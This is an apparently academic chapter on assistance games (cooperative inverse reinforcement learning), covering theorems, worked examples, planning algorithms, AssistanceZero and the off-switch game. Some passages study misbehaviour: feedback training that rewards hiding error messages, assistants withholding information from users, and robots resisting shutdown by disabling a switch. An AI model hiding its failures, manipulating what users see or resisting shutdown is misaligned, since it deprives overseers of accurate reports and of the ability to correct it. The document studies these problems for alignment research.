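In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if unobserved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to building helpful robots this way. First, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Second, making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. The owner would teach better by explaining the steps, pointing out the spare supplies and letting the robot try, and the robot would learn better by asking what the buttons do.

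"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) proposed a game, abbreviated CIRL, in which the human and the robot are both scored by the human's reward function. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game.

### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the human's action and b the robot's;
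- a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function R(s, a, b; θ), which says what each step is worth to a human with parameter θ;
- a prior distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions at the same time and observe each other's actions. Both receive the reward R(s, a, b; θ), but the robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the robot cannot use its reward to infer θ.

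This addresses the coffee objection. The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, which increases when the human gets coffee but not when the robot does. Learning changes the robot's belief about θ but not its goal.

The hidden-goal MDP, an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, also had a helper that was uncertain of a person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the human also chooses a policy and may accept a worse result now so that the robot can help more later. Designers don't have to add a bonus for teaching or asking questions, because both can raise the shared reward.

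### One planner in place of two

In an assistance game, the counterpart of an optimal policy is an optimal pair of policies, meaning one with the highest value. Finding such a pair is extremely hard in general. When each player has private observations, each must reason about what the other has seen and believes, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduces the two-player game to a single-agent POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The reduction works because the human's only private information is θ, which the human learns before play starts. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The human then takes the action assigned to the actual θ. Any pair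 of policies can be turned into instructions of this kind, and the players can carry out any instructions by simulating the coordinator, so the best achievable reward is the same in the game and the POMDP. For example, a vacuum robot with two floor states and two candidate rewards gives a POMDP with four hidden states.

The best policy in a POMDP needs only a belief, so at least one optimal pair of policies has the robot act only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human act on those two things and θ.

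The coordinator has a small state space but many possible instructions to choose from. If each player has four actions and there are two possible values of θ, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, or 64 combinations per step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning over beliefs as still intractable for a robot that must compute its strategy while it works, which is why specialised algorithms matter.

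### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a special case, the apprenticeship game, to compare assistance with IRL. The players take turns in a learning phase, then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase. They prove in Theorem 2 that in deployment the robot should maximise reward for the *mean* θ under its belief. The robot gets no more evidence about θ, so its belief is fixed, and the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. If rewards are linear in θ, each expected reward is the reward at the mean θ. This is the same expected-reward planning, with no added caution, that sends a robot across lava whose weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

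Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees the human's choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ < 0.5, two paperclips if θ > 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with mean 0.25, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ = 0.5, so 50 of each are still worth 50, but 90 of either item are worth only 45.

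The human can work all this out, and so is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49 the human slightly prefers staples. Making one of each gives up 0.02, since two staples are worth 1.02 and the mixed pair is worth 1. But this choice shows the robot that the human is nearly indifferent, so the robot makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples. Its output is then worth 50 rather than 45.9, a gain of 4.1 for the human.

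The switch happens where the first two totals are equal:

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, about 0.554. Between the two thresholds, the human's best response is to make one of each, whereas the expert does so only at 0.5. This proves Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. IRL is the right way for the robot to interpret an expert, but a human who knows that the robot uses IRL has a reason not to act like an expert.

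Here the robot's actions stay the same even if it learns of the new thresholds, because it now infers a mean θ of about 0.22 from two staples and still infers 0.5 from a mixed pair. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. The expected total rises only slightly, from 69.00 to 69.27, because θ falls between the thresholds about one time in nine. A robot that knew θ would raise it only to 69.28, so teaching removes about 98% of the regret.

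### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a larger case in simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the episode. The robot then starts from a random cell and steers itself for the second half. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each based on the distance to a known point. The robot infers the weights with a standard IRL method.

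Computing the human's exact best response would be too slow, so the "instructive" human uses a shortcut. It first works out φ_θ, the features that the robot would expect to see from someone with weights θ, averaged over many possible paths. It then chooses the single path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward earned along the way, the second penalises a misleading demonstration, and η sets their relative weight. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while the instructive human visits both good areas.

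They compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the averages:

| | Expert | Instructive |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the weights, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Error in the weights, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

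With ten features, regret falls by almost three quarters, although the inferred weights are hardly more accurate. The robot apparently learns what it needs to act well but stays wrong about much of the rest, which would matter if someone moved it to a different environment.

A follow-up varied how rational the robot expects the human to be, using a parameter that works like β in the Boltzmann model. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection gives the human no way to show it which of several rewards with the same best path is the right one.

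No people took part in this experiment. The simulated teacher had exact information about the learner's algorithm, which few real teachers have.

### The case for learning and acting together

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument for assistance. A reward-learning system first infers a reward and then optimises it, whereas an assistant has one policy that does both as needed, so it can take into account how its actions will affect what it learns.

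A cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis illustrates the difference. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and each player can prepare one unit per round. The robot can start on the bread before it knows which dish the human wants, because both recipes need it. A human who wants soup should begin with tomatoes, because only soup uses them. If the human begins with bread instead, the robot can infer a sandwich, even though both dishes contain bread. An ordinary IRL robot couldn't make that inference. When both players reason this way, they always finish in two rounds; otherwise they may need three.

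The same argument bears on reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this kind of training creates incentives for deception that assistance games remove. In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its failures. Lang and colleagues had earlier shown that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding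 error messages, because people give better ratings when they don't see any.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning. The best assistant cannot do worse, because learning first and acting later is one of the policies open to it. But this guarantee and the practical case for assistance both depend on the assistant's model of the situation being right.

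*Post-morteming my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a co-author of a 2019 paper on assistance, reports that assistance games never became widely used because they were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, it says, the default was to train a reward model on people's preferences and optimise the AI against it, with no human acting alongside the AI.

### What the players need to know about each other

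The theorems assume that both players know the prior over θ. In the office example, the human has to predict what the robot will infer from a mixed pair, which depends on the robot's prior. The theorems also assume that the set Θ contains the human's actual reward. In a related setting where a robot receives orders, Hadfield-Menell proves that a robot whose model of human preferences omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

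They also assume that the human knows θ, but people often have to find out what they like. His thesis gives the example of a woman who does not yet know whether she prefers coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and making it herself subtracts 0.1. Left alone, she soon learns her taste and gets 0.9 a day. A robot that watches her first choice and copies it forever gives her 0.5 a day on average, since that first choice was a guess. A better robot makes her a drink on the first day so that she can find out, lets her choose on the second, and serves her choice from then on. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied this problem with simulated people choosing repeatedly between options of unknown worth. Robots that modelled the learning helped, but those that treated the learner as a slightly noisy expert could leave the person worse off than having no robot.

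Coordination is a separate difficulty. Suppose the owner is equally likely to love lava or hate it, and demonstrates a route on a map without lava, where two routes are equally good. If the two have agreed that the left-hand route means "I love lava", the robot learns this without the owner giving up any reward. If they have agreed on nothing, the owner picks a route at random and the robot guesses about the lava. This is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If each follows a different code, the robot does the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell uses a construction like this to prove that two policies can be best responses to each other and still do worse than the best pair. The problem doesn't arise in Theorem 1 because a coordinator instructs both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call infeasible in reality.

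Players without a common code can develop one by playing repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both sides and measure the shortfall against about 63% of the best pair's reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can improve on that fraction under a standard assumption about computation. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players share a code from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls over 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 100. However, the human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which most people won't do.

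The robot also needs a model of how the human behaves. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a robot should expect people to teach. Suppose the robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and assigns probability 1/2 to grass being allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal human picks grass or pavement at random, while a teaching human always picks grass to show that it is allowed. When the human takes the pavement, a robot that expects a literal human lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, and a robot that expects a teacher lowers it to zero. If the human was in fact literal, there is still a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed, but the robot that expected a teacher has ruled it out, and no later evidence can raise its estimate above zero.

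They prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teaching)

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The second holds because the teaching human, by definition, does at least as well with the literal-minded robot as the literal human does. So a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal human.

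Milli and Dragan tested this with demonstrations from 60 people on small grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that took their demonstrations literally was right about the reward slightly more often than the one that assumed they were teaching, although the difference was not significant. This seems to be partly because people vary in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate this for each person did not help. A shared goal does give people a reason to teach, as Theorem 3 shows, but it is risky to design a robot that relies on them teaching as the model prescribes.

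Simulations of the cooking game in Hadfield-Menell's thesis also suggest that most of the benefit has to come from the human teaching the robot. The pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human also made random errors. When the human did not teach, they made it about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the human also made random errors.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that doesn't model rewards at all, because an assistant with a slightly wrong reward function can do direct harm. The assistant instead tries to increase people's influence over what happens next, whatever their goals are.

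### When the best assistant hides information

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state. Emmons and colleagues drop this assumption and ask whether an assistant that perfectly shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what the human sees. An action counts as interference if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state, could produce the other.

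In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions work with the rest of the system, but it can influence the user only by removing entries from the list. The optimal assistant removes the incompatible versions, and the user picks from what remains. In some games, *every* optimal pair of policies involves such interference.

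Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the classic decision-theory result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when it is judged at the level of the whole policy. A user who knows the assistant's policy can also keep accurate probabilities about the world, so they call the behavior interference rather than deception. However, real users seldom know the policy, and they can't tell from a shortened list why it was shortened.

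If the assistant can send messages freely, it can say which versions work and no longer needs to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees in order to learn the user's preferences. Suppose a user cares a great deal whether a computing job runs on a machine built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines available today use ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them accurately, the user's choice reveals only the brand preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals the more important preference, which the assistant needs for later decisions. Unlike in the list example, the user gains no extra information from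 this interference by knowing the assistant's policy. An optimal human could make the interference unnecessary by using today's choice as a code for the more important preference, but hardly anyone would do that. If the user and the assistant can send each other messages, the assistant no longer has this incentive to interfere.

Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information, even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two command flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page shows which flag is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user chooses between 1 and 0 half the time, often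 making mistakes, and between 7 and 0 the other half, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that such games exist for every positive β.

They also simulated a user choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. The user sees one attribute of each product, the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them, and the assistant can hide products from the user. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and the best policy hid more products as the assistant saw more attributes. When the user chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the best policy was to hide four of the five products and so make the choice for the user, even though the assistant had seen only two attributes and the user would have seen five if nothing were hidden. How much of the decision the assistant leaves to the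 user therefore depends on its estimate of β, and an assistant that underrates a competent user will take over choices the user would have made better.

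## Algorithms that solve assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can find the best pair of policies in an assistance game, but it may have an enormous number of pairs to search. Take a game in which each player moves once. The human has one of 10 possible preferences and chooses one of 5 actions. The robot sees the action and chooses one of 5 responses. A human policy gives an action for each preference, and a robot policy gives a response to each human action. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count

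M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

pairs of policies. Here that is 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, and longer games have far more.

### Leaving the human's rules out of the search

The 2016 planner's search takes a lot of computation because it considers rules that each give the human an action for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) showed that the planner doesn't have to list these rules, because the human knows θ and everything the robot knows.

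The planner works backwards from the last step. When it considers a robot plan σ, it already has the robot's current action a_R and the follow-up plan σ(a_H) that the robot would adopt after each human action a_H. It has also worked out the value of every follow-up plan in every state s, where s includes θ. This is enough to calculate what a human with that θ should do, so the planner simply takes the best action:

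V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(σ(a_H), s′), summing over next states s′ and maximising over a_H

In the cooking game, for example, the robot might plan to prepare meat now and bread next, whatever the human does. The human can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and wants either soup or a sandwich. The old method tries all 4² = 16 rules with this plan. The new one looks for the best action for each recipe separately, which takes 8 evaluations, and finds that a human who wants soup should prepare tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich can prepare bread. With six recipes, the old method would try 4,096 rules, while the new one would need 24 evaluations. The resulting policy is still optimal because, once the robot's plan is fixed, the action of a human who wants soup has no effect on what a human who wants a sandwich would get.

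Malik and colleagues prove that the change cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of M_H^|Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. They timed both methods on cooking games with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved even the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. When they added a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and theirs took five seconds.

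The new update also allows for people who make mistakes, whereas the 2016 result assumed a perfectly rational human. The planner can average over the human's actions instead of taking the maximum, using any probabilities that depend on the actions' values, such as those given by the Boltzmann formula.

The robot's own planning problem remains hard. In a second test, a scientist and a Mars rover shared control on a five-by-five grid with four rocks. Even with an approximate planner, Malik and colleagues needed up to two hours to compute a plan when each turn lasted two steps.

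### Teaching and interpretation at a fixed point

Cognitive scientists call a teacher who chooses actions partly for what they reveal pedagogic, and a listener who interprets them accordingly pragmatic. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, turned the idea into a planning method for assistance games. Let b be the robot's belief about θ, and suppose that the human knows b and sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Then

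P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ)

The first line is the Boltzmann model and the second is Bayes' rule. They are circular, because Q includes future rewards, which depend on the robot's new belief b′, which depends on the human's choice probabilities, which depend on Q. The planner works backwards, and at each step it has to find values that satisfy all of these relations at once.

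The equations can have more than one solution, just as the owner and robot in the lava example could agree on different codes. In an example from the paper, a human presses a blue or a red button to get a blue or a red object, and the equations hold equally well whether pressing the blue button means the human wants the blue object or the red one. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't favour it over the other.

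The method was tested on a simulated kitchen task with four recipes, in which the robot starts without knowing which one the human wants. The table gives the probability that the robot and the human cook the right dish.

| Human's β | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly error-prone human (β = 2.5) who teaches does about as well as a perfect one who doesn't. The human can teach just by pausing. In a simpler version with two recipes, the robot wrongly believes that the human wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, while a robot using ordinary IRL learns too little from the pause.

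These figures assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot. The pragmatic robot did clearly better with five recipes, but about the same as the other with two to four. Ten participants preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, so the pilot shows little about whether people teach without being asked.

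The method does not make planning tractable in general. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which the circular reasoning can stop early. It starts with a human who ignores the robot and a literal robot that expects such a human, as in IRL. It then adds a teaching human, who anticipates the literal robot, and a pragmatic robot, which expects the teaching human.

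The paper's example is a building game. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. The human wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the human wanting the wide shape.

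A human who wants the wide shape and ignores the robot always places her block at the side. One who wants the L is equally happy with the side or the top. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓

The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If the human instead starts on top, the robot is certain she wants an L and places its block at the side. She gets an L either way, even if she wanted the wide shape. The same happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below ⅓, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help. The paper calls this limit on what the robot can learn an *inference ceiling*.

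The teaching human breaks the tie by allowing for the literal robot's errors. This robot seldom errs after a block on top, because it infers that she wants an L, but it is less sure after a block at the side and errs more often. A perfectly rational human who wants the L therefore starts on top, and a pragmatic robot that accounts for this becomes certain of the wide shape after one block at the side. The effect is weaker with less rational humans. If the literal robot has β = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 20% to 71% for a human with β = 5. For a human with β = 1, it rises only to 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

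The general theorem applies to *action-separable* games. Every goal must have at least one signal of its own, and sending it must not reduce the pair's reward below what they would earn if the robot had known the goal from the start. The pair's policies are then optimal, because no pair can earn more than that. An algorithm can check both conditions and return the policies in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip game meets neither condition. Many values of θ lead the human to the same choice, and a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to signal that she is nearly indifferent.

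The paper calls its robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal, whatever the robot believed before. This is narrower than accepting shutdown, which the model leaves out. In reply to Milli and Dragan's warning about robots that expect teachers, the paper also argues that the extra responsiveness is useful even if the human isn't teaching. The block game only partly supports this argument. If the human ignores the robot and the 20% belief is accurate, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape 60% of the time and the literal robot 80%. But the literal robot always builds an L, so people who want the wide shape never get it.

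The experiments are calculations on this one game with different starting beliefs and levels of rationality, and no people took part.

### A building assistant for Minecraft

An action-separable game needs at least one human action for every goal, so the one-round method cannot handle a task with a vast number of goals. *AssistanceZero* studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are over 20,000 possible actions, most of which place or break a particular block. The reward is 1 for an action that brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 for an action that takes it further away. Some help, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

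The researchers fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to respond to it as well as possible, which makes the assistant's task a POMDP. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, so it is a noisy measure of the assistant's own, and the clearest pattern early in training was that the assistant usually placed the wrong blocks. They then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing correct blocks, after which it built 7% of the house. The modified problem is no longer an assistance game, however, and the researchers warn that an assistant trained this way could gain reward by stopping the human from building.

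Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching a tree of possible moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns, and in an assistance game both depend on a human whose goal is hidden. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the type of block that the plan has in each cell, as well as to suggest moves and estimate future reward. Each simulated step of the search goes as follows:

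1. The search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state and averages the reward over the predicted plans.
4. On reaching a new position, it asks the network for an estimate of future reward and updates the values of the moves that led there.

If the network gives a 70% chance that a stone block belongs in a certain cell, placing one has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. After each batch of games, the network learns to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards, human actions and plans from those games. The true plans are available because training is done in simulation.

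The researchers tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training, with a human model that imitates real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results, so its benefit lies in training the network.

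The choice of human model also affected how useful the assistant was. The researchers compared eight models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that pursue the reward built much faster than people, predicted people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. These included an approximation of Boltzmann rationality, which makes the planning equations easier to work with. Models that only imitate people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Models that combine imitation with search produced the best assistants.

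The assistant saved the simulated human about 65 actions per house with the combined model. Two assistants trained by imitation, in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model, saved only 4 or 5. The researchers did not compare the first assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they found hard to apply to this game.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with one of the imitation-trained assistants and with an expert human helper. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built walls too high and the player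 broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

None of this proves that the assistant is optimal or close to it. The network only approximates the correct belief about the plan, the search examines a tiny fraction of the possible futures, and no theorem bounds the resulting loss. Even a perfect solution would be the best response only to the simulated human. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the results are little evidence of how the assistant would behave with someone who wanted something very different.

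### Learning to cooperate with a guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a bound on the loss, but for a much simpler game, in which the one-move game from the start of this section repeats for T rounds. The human's preference may change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. In each round the human sees the current preference and acts, and the robot responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the 2016 game, the robot can learn from this reward, so the method needs an accurate reward after every round.

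They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward earned)

The benchmark of about 63% corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e, and for this α the average regret per round vanishes.

To get there, they first imagine a planner that controls both players. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the human's best reply is easy to find, so the planner needs to search only the robot's policies. In the example this reduces 30 billion pairs to 5⁵ = 3,125 policies, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. They then write a robot policy as a set S of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the robot's response to it, with at most one response per action. Its value for a human with preference θ is the reward of the best pair in the set:

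V(S; θ) = max r(a_H, a_R; θ) over the pairs (a_H, a_R) in S

This function is *submodular*, meaning that a new pair never adds more as the set grows. Suppose the human's two actions are buttons that only send signals, and there are six equally common preferences. Response A satisfies preferences 1 to 4, B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. B satisfies three preferences on its own, but only one more when added to A. A planner that starts with the best single response chooses A and can then satisfy only five preferences, while B and C together satisfy all six.

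Efficient algorithms can get within a known factor of the best value of a submodular function. The one used here first optimises over fractional policies, such as half B and half C for the same button, because this is easier. It then rounds the fractions at random to choose one response for each button. Suppose there are five buttons, and for each the fractional policy gives a weight of 1/5 to a response that satisfies a certain preference. These weights add up to 1, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the fractional problem. If the algorithm rounds each button independently, the chance that at least one button gets such a response is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67. With n buttons and weights of 1/n, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

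The proof that no efficient algorithm can beat this factor in every game assumes that RP ≠ NP, meaning that randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP. It uses the *maximum coverage* problem, in which one chooses k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some k sets cover all the elements or no k sets cover much more than 63% of them. Any such problem becomes an assistance game if one treats the elements as preferences, the sets as robot responses and the k choices as buttons, as in the six-preference example. An efficient pair of learners that approached, say, 70% of the best reward would reveal which case holds. The result concerns the hardest games, and many others may be easier.

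In the real game no planner controls both players, so the human, who sees every preference, runs the planner's algorithm privately and plays her half of its policy. The robot has to learn the other half from the rewards and start again whenever the policy changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore make the planner change policy only about √T times. A robot that has to follow that many changes loses about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms.

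With the shared code that improves the rate to √T, the robot doesn't need this search. After each change, the human uses her actions to spell out a warning signal and then the robot's new policy. If the human and the robot have five actions each and there are 10,000 rounds, the warning takes 12 actions and the policy takes 5. The warning is a random string drawn after the preferences are fixed, so it is unlikely to occur by accident.

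The constants make the guarantees weaker than these rates suggest. If the constant hidden in the notation is 1, the T^(3/4) bound for the five-by-five game exceeds the total reward available until T reaches about 200 billion rounds, or about 80 million with the shared code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

The guarantee also fails if preferences can react to what the players do. Suppose there are three preferences and two buttons, and the robot must name the current preference. A fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight can handle the two most common preferences, so it is right at least two-thirds of the time. But after seeing a given button, the robot can name only one preference with a probability above ½, so with two buttons there is always a preference that it names correctly at most half the time.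 An adversary who knows the players' strategies can choose that preference in every round, so the players fall short of the best pair's full reward by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. People's preferences are not adversarial, but they do respond to the help people receive.

The proofs also do not cover tasks such as building a house, in which one preference governs a long series of moves. Many standard learning algorithms would work for the robot, but the human's algorithm is demanding. In the five-by-five game, she must keep fractional weights on 25 pairs of actions, update them after every round of play, and round them off with the same random numbers each time.

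## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes a robot defer

None of the assistance games so far lets the human switch the robot off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would have the same reason. Each player in their game makes at most one decision, so the main result takes only a few lines to prove.

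### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action is worth U to her. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can:

- act, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the switch);
- wait, which means that it proposes the action and lets her either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

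Both players receive the same payoff, and the scale is set so that a robot that is off earns 0.

| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two options:

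Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative with such a human, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The proof compares the options for each possible value of U. Waiting yields the larger of U and 0, so it never yields less than acting or switching off. It yields more than acting whenever U is negative, and more than switching off whenever U is positive. If U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative, waiting is better on average than either alternative.

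Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts without waiting, it gets 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting raises the average to 9, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The difference, Δ = 2, is the expected harm the human prevents.

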